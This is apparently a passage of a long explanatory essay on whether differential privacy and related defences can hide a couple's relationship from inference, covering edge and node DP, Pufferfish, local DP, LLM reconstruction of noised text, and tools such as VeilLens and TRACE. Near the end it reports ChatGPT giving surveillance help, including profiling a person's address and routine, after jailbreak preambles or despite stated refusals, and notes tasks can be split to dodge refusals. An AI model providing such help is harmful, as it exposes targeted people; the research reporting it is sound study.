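All of this assumes that users trust the platform with the full network. If they don't, each user's device can add noise before sending anything, but the error is much larger. *Trinqet* (2026) gives formulas for the error under edge DP in both cases. Ignoring constant factors, they imply a typical error of about 200 triangles for the invented platform if it holds the data, and about 270,000 if each device adds its own noise. *Trinqet* proposes a compromise in which several servers compute the count together without seeing each other's data, and jointly add the noise.

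### When a relationship changes five ties

A relationship usually affects other people's ties. Suppose Ana and Ben become a couple. Ben then connects with Chloe, and Ana connects with Ben's mother and his running partner. Chloe and the running partner meet at a dinner and connect too. The relationship has added five ties to the network, including the one between Ana and Ben.

Edge DP limits the effect of each tie separately, so a relationship that changes five ties can multiply an observer's odds by up to e^(5ε). At ε = 1 this is about 148, rather than the 2.7 for one tie. An observer who starts at 0.1% could reach odds of 148 to 999, or a probability of about 13%, compared with 0.27% if the relationship had changed only one tie.

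An ordinary statistic can reach this ceiling. Suppose an observer knows the rest of the network, and knows that it has 1,005 ties if Ana and Ben are a couple and 1,000 if they aren't. The platform publishes the number of ties with Laplace noise at ε = 1. If they are a couple, the published figure is above 1,005 half the time, and any such figure multiplies the observer's odds that they are a couple by the full factor of 148. Most observers know far less and would learn less.

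Node DP does better here because Ana accounts for three of the ties and Chloe for the other two. In the version that treats any change to one person's ties as one step, the relationship takes two steps, so the limit is e² and a probability of 0.1% can rise to at most about 0.7%. The platform could also keep edge DP and divide ε by five, which would require five times as much noise, but it would have to know that a relationship changes five ties and not fifteen.

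### The difference between a record and its consequences

*No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), by Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, is the standard statement of this problem. They distinguish hiding a person's record from hiding the person's participation in whatever produced the data. When someone joins a social network, some of their friends may meet and form ties with each other. Deleting the person's record leaves those ties in place, so the data still contain evidence that the person took part.

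In one of their examples, a contagious disease infects either all ten members of a household or none. A noisy count of cases at that address satisfies DP with one person as the privacy unit. But the true count is either 0 or 10, so the published figure can change the odds that a particular member is ill by a factor of e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 at ε = 1.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala argue that nobody can guarantee both privacy and usefulness without assuming something about how the data arise. Suppose a mechanism's output is useful enough to let an observer tell at least two possible networks apart 99% of the time. Suppose also that one of those networks arises if Ana and Ben are a couple and the other arises if they aren't. An observer who knows this, and who initially considers both possibilities equally likely, can learn the truth from the output with 99% accuracy. A mechanism could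 avoid this only if its output didn't distinguish any two networks, which would make it useless.

Hehir and colleagues give the example of a hive with two queens, where every other pair of insects is more likely to cooperate if the queens do. Suppose the hive has 100 insects, and each of the other pairs cooperates with probability 60% if the queens cooperate and 40% if they don't. The number of cooperating pairs will be around 2,970 if the queens cooperate and 1,980 if they don't. Even with edge DP at ε = 0.01, which adds noise with an average size of 100, an observer could tell from the published count whether the queens cooperate and be wrong less than 1% of the time.

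This resembles the Terry Gross example, and a defender of DP could again answer that the observer learned the secret from everybody else's data. That answer works well for the study of smoking and cancer, since the link between them would exist whether or not a particular neighbour smoked. It works less well for Ana and Ben. Chloe and the running partner know each other only because Ana and Ben are a couple, so their tie is a result of the secret rather than part of a general pattern.

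Even so, researchers often claim that edge DP prevents anyone from inferring a single tie. Hehir and colleagues found versions of this claim in many papers, some of them influential. One is the survey by Jiang and colleagues, though it also warns that dependence between people's data may seriously weaken the guarantee. Hehir and colleagues suggest that researchers make the claim because the accurate description is so awkward. With a questionnaire, the two datasets that DP compares correspond to a person's real choice of whether to fill it in. But nobody chooses between two social networks that differ by exactly one tie, and it isn't clear whether that choice would be Ana's or Ben's.

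### Naming the secret and the assumptions

Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed a replacement called Pufferfish, which they published in full in 2014. Instead of a privacy unit, the publisher specifies three things:

- the secrets, such as "Ana and Ben are a couple" and "Ana and Ben are not a couple"
- which pairs of secrets an observer must not be able to tell apart
- a set of probability distributions that describe the ways the data might have arisen

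For every listed pair of secrets s and s′, every distribution θ in the set that gives both a chance of being true, and every output ω, a mechanism M satisfies Pufferfish if

Pr[M(D) = ω | s, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D) = ω | s′, θ],

and the same holds with s and s′ swapped. D is the dataset, which is now random as well, so the probabilities cover both the noise and everything the secret might have caused. By Bayes' theorem, an observer whose beliefs match one of the listed distributions can't multiply the odds of the secret by more than e^ε.

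If the platform assumes that a relationship changes at most five ties, it can satisfy Pufferfish at ε = 1 by publishing its count of ties with noise five times as large. A prior probability of 0.1% can then rise to at most 0.27%, as before. If the relationship really changed eight ties, the factor would be e^(8/5), or about 5, and the ceiling would rise only modestly, to about 0.5%.

The harder problem is deciding which distributions to list. If the list includes something like the beehive, the platform can't publish anything useful. If it leaves out the beliefs of a well-informed observer, the guarantee doesn't cover that observer. An agent that has read Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's posts has different beliefs about their ties from a stranger, so the platform would need to anticipate what agents can find out. Ordinary DP avoids this problem because it assumes nothing about the observer, but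 it gives no general limit on what the observer can infer about a relationship.

### How much the other ties reveal

Several researchers have kept DP and asked what it implies when data are correlated. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, study the largest factor by which a DP release can change an observer's odds about one entry in the data. If the entries are independent, the factor is e^ε, as in the basic odds bound. If two entries are always identical, like those of identical twins, it is e^(2ε), and for n identical entries it is e^(nε).

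Real ties fall somewhere in between. Ghosh and Kleinberg found an exact formula for yes-or-no data in which entries tend to be true together, and learning that one is true never makes another less likely, whatever else is known. To apply it, let each entry be a possible tie. Suppose m other ties each exist with probability p if Ana and Ben are connected and probability q if they aren't, and are otherwise independent. The formula then reduces to

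largest factor = e^ε × [(p + (1 − p) × e^(−ε)) / (q + (1 − q) × e^(−ε))]^m.

The table uses invented probabilities, with ε = 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%.

| Other ties | Largest factor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None affected | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 4 ties, certain if Ana and Ben are connected and impossible if not | 148 | 12.9% |
| 4 ties, 80% likely if connected and 20% if not | 27 | 2.6% |
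| 40 ties, 55% likely if connected and 45% if not | 110 | 9.9% |

The calculation with five ties was therefore pessimistic in assuming that the relationship determines the other four. If the relationship only makes them more likely, the ceiling falls from 13% to under 3%. But the last row shows that many slight effects can expose a relationship almost as much as a few certain ones. A couple whose relationship slightly changes the habits of 40 acquaintances may be nearly as exposed as a couple who introduced two friends.

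The most ordinary mechanism, a total with Laplace noise, reaches these ceilings. Ghosh and Kleinberg also show that in some large networks, a tiny increase in ε past a critical value can greatly raise the ceiling on what an observer can infer. Their short 2017 summary under the same title compares this jump to the abrupt change in a magnet's behaviour at a critical point. A platform that has tested one value of ε therefore can't assume that a slightly larger one is nearly as safe.

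They prove a second limit for data whose entries depend only weakly on one another. They measure the influence of one entry on another as half the logarithm of the largest factor by which changing the first can change the probability of any value of the second. If the total influence on each entry is at most 1 − δ (a different δ from the one in the looser version of DP), the odds can change by a factor of at most e^(2ε/δ). With a total influence of 0.5, the exponent is 4ε, so a platform that wants to limit the factor to 2.7 can set ε to 0.25. The condition is demanding. In the table's example with probabilities of 80% and 20%, each of the four ties alone has an influence of about 1.4 on Ana and Ben's tie, so the theorem doesn't apply.

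Rastogi and colleagues asked which observers the 2006 form of DP protects against. They studied a version in which the number of ties is public and one tie can be swapped for another. They proved that it limits what an observer can infer about a tie if the observer believes, roughly, that the presence of one tie never makes another more likely. But one friendship usually does make others more likely, since people with mutual friends tend to meet. If each tie is positively correlated with at most k − 1 others, the exponent grows from ε to kε. With k = 5 and ε = 1, this again gives a factor of 148.

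Rastogi and colleagues also proposed a way to publish triangle counts with much less noise by assuming a weaker observer. This observer knows at most log m ties for certain in a network of m people, and considers every other tie very unlikely. They thought this reasonable in 2009, when Facebook users could see only their friends and their friends' friends. For 10,000 people, log m is about nine. An agent that can read public friend lists and tagged photographs would know many more ties, so a stronger model does undermine this guarantee.

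The method also has an advantage only in very large networks. Its noise grows with the square of log m instead of with m, the number of people, but the constants are very large. For triangles, the scale of the noise at ε = 1 is (288 × log m)². With 10,000 people, that is about 7 million, compared with 9,998 for ordinary edge DP without any limit on ties. The method adds less noise than ordinary edge DP only above roughly 24 million people.

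Hehir and colleagues translate edge DP into Pufferfish, treating each possible tie as a secret. If ties form independently, edge DP at ε is equivalent to Pufferfish at ε, so the popular claim about single ties is true in that case. They also prove a weaker result for networks whose ties are dependent. If learning whether a tie exists never changes the probability of any arrangement of the other ties by more than a factor of e^α, then edge DP at ε implies Pufferfish at ε + α.

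α can be calculated from how well the rest of the network predicts a tie. Suppose an observer who knew every other tie would put the odds of a connection between any two people between 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 20, depending on how those other ties were arranged. The highest odds are 50 times the lowest, so e^α is at most 50. At ε = 1, the observer's odds can then rise by a factor of at most 2.7 × 50, or about 136, which would raise a 0.1% probability to at most about 12%. If some arrangement would make the observer 90% sure of a tie that started at 0.1%, e^α would have to be at least about 9,000, and the limit would be useless.

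Therefore, α measures how much the other ties would reveal about Ana and Ben even if the platform had deleted their tie. Calculating α is usually difficult, and Hehir and colleagues manage it only for one family of network models, whose parameters directly give a bound on it. An observer may also learn far less than the upper limit of ε + α, because noisy statistics reveal much less than the full list of other ties.

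### Publishing a model or the network itself

A platform might also want to release a model trained on its network. A graph neural network, for example, predicts something about each person, such as their interests, by combining their details with those of their friends, so friends often get similar predictions. One group of attacks in *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares the model's output probabilities for two people and guesses that they are connected if the difference is small. If the platform trained the model under edge DP, post-processing would extend the guarantee to any such comparison, but the guarantee would cover only Ana and Ben's own tie, not the other ties that theirs caused.

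Some platforms and research groups release the network itself but leave out the ties people have chosen to hide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker could recover those ties. They used three networks of websites or people and three of scientific papers that cite each other. In each, they hid 10% of the ties at random and mixed them with an equal number of pairs with no tie.

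The hidden ties were easy to spot because the people involved were still close together in the rest of the network. Among users of the music service LastFM in Asia, pairs with a hidden tie were 2.5 steps apart on average, compared with 5.6 for pairs with no tie. Omitting a tie is even stricter than hiding it with noise, since the published network no longer depends on the tie's record. But omitting it still doesn't hide the relationship because, as Kifer and Machanavajjhala explained, the rest of the data still shows the tie's effects.

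Wu and colleagues propose changing the rest of the network too. Their program trains an attacker to predict ties from a draft of the published network, then adds and removes ties to make the attacker fail on the hidden ones, while keeping the draft as close to the original as possible. It repeats this hundreds of times, regularly training a new attacker from scratch. On Cora, one of the citation networks, most of the eight attacks they tried fell to an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. Two edge-DP methods and most of the other defences they compared could not lower the attack's AUC that far, and generally left the network less useful at the same level of protection.

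Wu and colleagues do offer a theorem that covers every possible attacker, but it gives little assurance to any particular couple. It uses a result from information theory called Fano's inequality:

chance that the attacker makes an error ≥ (H − I − 1) / log N.

H is the uncertainty about the hidden ties before publication, I is the information that the published network reveals about them, and N is the number of possible sets of hidden ties. Nobody has calculated I for any of the networks, so the theorem doesn't supply a number. Wu and colleagues argue that I falls as their program runs, but the proof assumes, among other things, that certain related quantities stay constant during training. The inequality also counts any imperfect answer as an error, even if the attacker correctly identifies 999 of 1,000 hidden ties, including Ana and Ben's.

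The defence also protects only the ties on the list that the platform gives the program. On Cora, an attack on the listed ties did no better than guessing, but a program could still predict other missing ties from the same published network with an AUC of about 0.81. Wu and colleagues count this as a success because researchers want to predict missing ties. But if Ana and Ben had deliberately never connected on the platform, the published network would still help to predict their tie.

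Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the average risk and may leave some people much more exposed than others. Their attackers also had only the published network. An observer who was already 62% sure about Ana and Ben from public posts would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 6 to reach 90%, and an average AUC of 0.5 doesn't rule out evidence that strong for a particular pair.

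## Can posts be altered, or models restricted, in a way that gives a guarantee?

In every case so far where differential privacy applied, an organisation held the data and added the noise. Ana could instead add noise herself before a post leaves her phone, ask a model to find and remove revealing details, or hope that the observer's model refuses to help. Only adding noise comes with a provable privacy guarantee.

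### Noise that the poster adds

Computer scientists call this version local differential privacy, or local DP. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, define it as follows. For any two inputs x and x′ that a person might have, and every output z,

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = z].

Local differential privacy compares any two things that one person might submit, because nobody holds the whole dataset. This makes it much stricter than the ordinary definition. Companies have used it on a large scale. According to Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, Google was the first, with statistics from its Chrome browser.

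The simplest local mechanism is randomised response. Suppose Ana has two pictures from Saturday, one with Ben and one without, and wants to post the one with Ben. A small program posts her true choice with probability p and the other picture with probability 1 − p. Seeing either picture can then change an observer's odds about her choice by a factor of at most p / (1 − p). Setting that factor equal to e^ε gives

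p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | True choice goes out | Other picture goes out | Largest change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 148 |

At ε = 5 the program overrules Ana about once in 150 posts, so it hides very little.

Even at ε = 1, the program hides only which picture Ana preferred. If it posts the one with Ben, everyone can see that they met on Saturday. To hide the meeting as well, the program would have to post a picture of the two of them on 27% of the Saturdays they spent apart, because local DP requires any output that is possible under one truth to be possible under every other. An image generator could produce such pictures, but Ana's friends would then often see pictures of meetings that never happened.

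A survey can still be accurate with this many false answers because the errors average out. Suppose 10,000 people say whether they have a partner, each through the same program at ε = 1, and 40.8% of the submitted answers are yes. If the true share is s, the expected share of yes answers is 0.731s + 0.269(1 − s). Solving for s gives an estimate of 30%, which is usually correct to within about two percentage points, even though no single answer reveals much.

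Ana's followers want to know what Ana did, so they can't average over a crowd, but an observer can average over her posts. Suppose she would always choose the picture with Ben if they were a couple and never otherwise, and the program makes a fresh random choice for each of ten posts, for a total ε of 10. If they are a couple, about seven posts will show him. The product of the ten likelihood ratios is then typically about 100, which raises the observer's estimate from 0.1% to about 9%.

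Ana could reach ε = 0 without any randomness by never posting a picture with Ben, whether or not they are a couple. That rule reveals nothing because it is the same in both cases, but she has to give up all those pictures. It also covers only her choice of whether to show Ben. Her worktop can still reveal the relationship, and Chloe can still post the dinner.

### Noise in the words

Text is harder to protect because a person can write so many different things. Suppose a program has to hide which of 1,000 possible captions Ana wrote. Randomised response works with any number of options, and here it would publish the true caption with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 999). At ε = 1 that is 0.27%, so her followers would almost never see what she wrote. Publishing the true caption half the time would require an ε of 6.9. A 20-word caption with 10,000 possible words in each position has 10⁸⁰ versions,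 so the same odds would require an ε of about 184.

Researchers have tried to get round this by protecting one word at a time and by treating similar words differently from dissimilar ones. In a typical method, a program converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, adds random noise to the numbers, and writes down the word whose numbers are closest to the result. Most of these methods satisfy a weaker condition called metric local DP, in which the limit depends on the distance d between two words:

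Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = z].

Under this condition, a reader may be unable to tell whether Ana wrote "boyfriend" or "husband", but can probably tell that she didn't write "dentist". Someone hiding a relationship needs nearly the opposite, because either "boyfriend" or "husband" would reveal it.

The ε also adds up over the words. The restaurant reviews that Meisenbacher and colleagues used average about 208 words, so a strict-looking ε of 1 per word adds up to about 208 for an average review. The corresponding limit on the odds, e²⁰⁸, has 91 digits. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) compares rewriting methods at values of ε from 0.1 to 2,500. At the top of that range, the guarantee still holds but puts no useful limit on what any particular reader could learn.

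Text can still reveal who wrote it after noise is added. Meisenbacher and colleagues trained a program to recognise which of ten frequent reviewers wrote a review. It was right about 95% of the time on the original reviews. They then applied a method that replaces only the words it rates as most sensitive, at ε = 1 per word. A program trained on similarly altered reviews still named the right author 83% of the time.

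Meisenbacher and colleagues also asked language models to restore the garbled reviews, giving each model three examples of garbled and original text. After GPT-4o mini rewrote the reviews, the same kind of program could name the author only 69% of the time, perhaps because the model's style had replaced some of the reviewer's. But rewriting by Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the success rate of a different attacker, one trained on ordinary reviews, from 43% to 58%. The researchers therefore suggest that people who publish such text should have a model rewrite it first, as an extra layer of protection.

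Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, found more alarming results. They added noise to 284 short Wikipedia passages and asked models to recover the originals. At ε = 12 per word, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered at least one removed detail, such as a name, date or place, in 94.0% of the passages, and ChatGPT-4o did so in 91.2%. At the smallest ε they tested, the attack had no significant effect.

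The method relied on the models having seen the passages in training. Given a garbled paragraph about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest, a model could fill in Copenhagen and the previous year's winning song because it had been trained on text about the contest. No model has memorised Ana's captions, so the 94% is weak evidence about her case. But an observer who has read Chloe's posts knows things about Ana's weekend, and a model given that information could fill in gaps in the same way.

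This is consistent with the proof that processing cannot weaken differential privacy, because an ε of 12 for a single word already allows the odds to change by a factor of about 163,000.

Relationships remain explicit in some of these rewritings. In one of Pang and colleagues' examples, a man living in Taiwan mentions that he is married to a Taiwanese woman. Adding word-by-word noise at ε = 8 turned most of his paragraph into nonsense but kept "married" and the names of his city and home province. A second method, which uses a language model to paraphrase the text with some randomness in word choice, produced a fluent version that described him as "happily married to a Taiwanese national".

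The rewriting also damages the post. *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) finds that two quite different methods both made the style of texts less interactive and less persuasive, which is a serious loss on a social network. *DP-IPI* (2026) reduces the damage in medical notes by rewriting only the details that could indirectly identify a patient. The notes stayed about as useful as the originals, while rewriting everything made them less useful as ε fell. But this method adds noise only to the words that a program has flagged, so Ana's program would have to identify in advance which words mattered, and k-anonymity has the same weakness because it relies on a list of quasi-identifiers.

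Good prose with a meaningful ε is possible when the text draws on many authors' documents. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) has a language model write new text from a batch of private documents. At each word, the program works out how much each document would shift the model's choice, caps that shift and averages over the batch. With 50 documents, each one has a fiftieth of the influence it would have alone, so the ordinary randomness of a language model is enough to hide it. A clinic could use this to publish realistic but invented notes. Averaging can't protect Ana's post, because she is its only source.

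### Editing until a model can no longer tell

Most people who worry about their posts do something simpler. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Through Their Eyes*, interviewed 17 people in China about what AI could infer from their videos. Some blurred parts of the picture or limited what they posted, but they often doubted that this would work against advanced AI. Their doubts are reasonable, because a person has to guess which details a model will use.

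VeilLens, the photo-editing tool from Jin and colleagues, replaces the guess with a test. The user first sets a limit, such as being willing to reveal the region but not the city. The tool then works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 lists the details in the picture that support a more precise inference, with a reason for each.
2. Other programs find each detail in the picture and outline it.
3. The user accepts or rejects each proposed edit, and an image generator repaints the accepted areas. It keeps harmless features such as colour and shape.
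4. GPT-5 examines the new picture. If it can still infer too much, the tool covers the details it has already handled and searches for others.

Gemini 3.1 Pro located 40.2% of 500 street photographs to within half a kilometre before editing, and 14.6% after the editing loop. Asking an image generator just once to remove location clues achieved most of that reduction, bringing the figure down to 17.4%. Repeated editing did help in a smaller test on 100 pictures, where the share located within a kilometre fell from 29% to 13% after one round, 8% after two and 5% after three.

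The results for relationships look much better. The four models that had labelled 67.5% to 73.1% of pairs correctly on unedited pictures got only 4.1% to 5.8% right after editing. But the tool anonymised the two people's faces and didn't search for clues such as posture or a breakfast table, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether that search works on relationships.

The fall from about 70% to about 5% also overstates how much evidence the editing removed. An observer who answered "professional" every time would score 35.8%, and one who always answered "no relationship" would score about 21%. The models must often have given some other wrong answer or no usable answer, perhaps because they could no longer make out the people they had to compare.

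Anonymised faces are also a strange thing to post. Jin and colleagues asked 25 people about edited pictures, and they chose the edited version as their favourite in 106 of 150 cases, but those choices concerned locations. Jin and colleagues did not ask whether people would share a dinner picture with their partner's face removed. If mostly couples with something to hide did this, the missing face would itself be a clue. If 10% of hidden couples and 1% of other pairs posted such pictures, the likelihood ratio would be 10, the same as for Chloe's dinner picture in the earlier example.

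Jin and colleagues don't promise perfect removal, and their tool isn't meant to stop the platform itself, an expert who investigates by hand, or anyone with private information beyond the picture. It also checks one picture at a time, so it would miss the worktop that appears in both Ana's and Ben's pictures. Jin and colleagues leave checks across several pictures to future work.

The protection also depends on which model does the checking. When Jin and colleagues used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash could locate 9% of 100 edited pictures to within half a kilometre, down from 38%. When they used a weaker model that runs on the user's own hardware, the figure was 18%. The user therefore gets better protection by sending the unedited picture to an AI company than by keeping it at home.

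TRACE, introduced in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), does something similar for text. One model guesses a private fact from a post and explains its reasoning step by step, and a second model is used to measure which words have the most weight in the guess. A model then rewrites the post using the explanation and the list of words, and the cycle repeats. On comments by invented people, the share of GPT-4o's guesses that were correct fell from 70.6% to 33.9%. A model scored the rewritten posts about 87 out of 100 for meaning, readability and invented content, so the loss of quality was moderate.

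The protection varied a great deal between facts. With Llama 2 13B as the attacker, correct guesses about location fell from 73.6% to 6.9%, but those about relationship status fell only from 57.1% to 28.6%. Yan and colleagues point out that rewriting can't do much for facts with few possible values, such as gender. The same probably applies to relationship status, which has only a handful of possible values, while a location could be any of thousands of towns. TRACE doesn't test whether an attacker can work out who the partner is, so even a perfect result would leave that open.

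### Getting the model to refuse

Yan and colleagues also tried to make the attacker's model decline to answer. Their program adds a short string of text to the end of a post and keeps changing it at random until a model that reads the post tends to begin its reply with "I cannot" or an apology. On its own, this cut the accuracy of four downloadable models' guesses to below 7% and left the original text of the post unchanged. The search needs the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, so they couldn't run it on GPT-4o or Gemini. An observer can also delete the string before asking the model.

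AI companies can instead build models to refuse surveillance requests, and Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested how often ChatGPT does. Between March and May 2026, they gave its free web version 110 requests covering seven kinds of surveillance. Half were plain and half used tricks to get around refusals. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests, or 60%. Repeating the refused ones with a standard preamble raised the total to 41. Across both kinds of request, it helped with 12 of 17 about targeting individuals and 11 of 16 about inferring private facts.

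One reply to a plain request for how to profile a person from a name and a city explained how to combine public records, social media and data brokers' listings to work out the person's home address and daily routine. Three other replies contained a refusal followed by working code for a reduced version of the request.

The 60% applies to these requests and can't be extended to surveillance requests in general. Hussain and Vincent wrote them to cover a wide range of cases, ran each one once, and couldn't find out which version of the model was answering. Most were for methods, plans or code. ChatGPT might well refuse less often if somebody uploaded Ana's and Ben's posts and asked whether the two were a couple, because that question sounds like gossip. Yan and colleagues note that requests to infer personal facts from text look harmless and generally don't trigger a model's safety training.

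Even a model that always refused would stop only the people who use it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download and run without going through a company, guessed 54.5% of the private facts in a set of comments, compared with 70.6% for GPT-4o. An observer can also split the job so that no single request mentions a relationship, for example by requesting a description of a kitchen and then, separately, a comparison of two worktops.

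Unlike anything Ana can do herself, refusal can cover Chloe's pictures as well as Ana's, because it acts on the question. The company also sees the requests and can act on them later. Hussain and Vincent recount that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media for protests.

### The three protections compared

| | Noise added by the poster | Editing guided by a model | Refusal by the model |
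|---|---|---|---|
| What it promises | A limit of e^ε on how far the post can change anyone's odds | Nothing, but tests find fewer correct inferences on average | Nothing, and the company can change the rules |
| Against whom | Everyone, including users of future models | Models like those in the tests, looking at one picture or one person's text | People who use that model and ask openly |
| Cost to the post | At small ε, false pictures or unreadable text | Some repainted areas or blander wording; missing faces if the secret is a relationship | None |
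| What friends publish | Not covered | Covered only if the friends edit their posts too | Covered whenever the model refuses |

Ana is least likely to use the protection with the strongest guarantee. Restricting models is the only protection that covers her friends' posts, but it depends on which model the observer chooses. Combining the protections doesn't produce a guarantee either, because a proof about Ana's posts doesn't cover Chloe's.

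### Protection without a proof

The best argument for measured protection is that it can remove a lot of evidence. In the earlier example, five everyday clues with a combined likelihood ratio of 4,800 raised the observer's estimate from 0.1% to 83%. If Ana repaints her worktop, she removes a clue with a ratio of 8, and the estimate falls to 38%. If she also stops posting from her neighbourhood in the evenings, she removes a clue with a ratio of 5, and the estimate falls to 11%. She still has no formal guarantee, but an observer with a long list of suspected couples would probably look at somebody else first. She can't easily get below 11%, because the remaining clues are two pictures that friends posted and the pattern of friends she shares with Ben.

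A measurement can also be more informative than a proof. A privacy guarantee with a total ε of 208 is mathematically valid but rules out practically nothing. Ana can get a rough idea of her risk from the finding that a strong model can still locate 14.6% of edited pictures, even though that finding is not a guarantee.

The main objection is that a measurement covers only the models that existed when it was made, while a post can stay online for decades and anyone can save a copy and try again with a better model. In VeilLens's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash placed 15.8% of the unedited street pictures within half a kilometre, and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, placed 14.4% of the edited ones. At that distance, one generation of progress cancelled nearly all the protection from editing. The editing held up better at ten kilometres, where the newer model located 34.0% of the edited pictures and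 the older one 46.4% of the originals.

An average is also less reassuring for one person than for a population, because Ana can't tell whether her picture is among the 14.6%. VeilLens does warn users when its final check still finds a problem, and 18 of 100 pictures in one run reached the limit on rounds of editing. But a clean result means only that GPT-5 found nothing, and the observer may have a better model or more pictures, or may know Ben. Jin and colleagues also didn't mention the editing in their prompts to the attacking models, so an attacker who looks for repainted areas might do better. And if a clean result persuades Ana to post a picture she would otherwise have kept private, the tool has made her less safe.

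How much this matters depends on how long the secret has to last. If Ana and Ben plan to tell their families at Christmas, halving the evidence until then may be all they need. Someone hiding from a violent former partner has to assume that today's edited pictures will still be online when much better models arrive. For that person, never posting the picture, whatever the truth is, is much safer than any edit.
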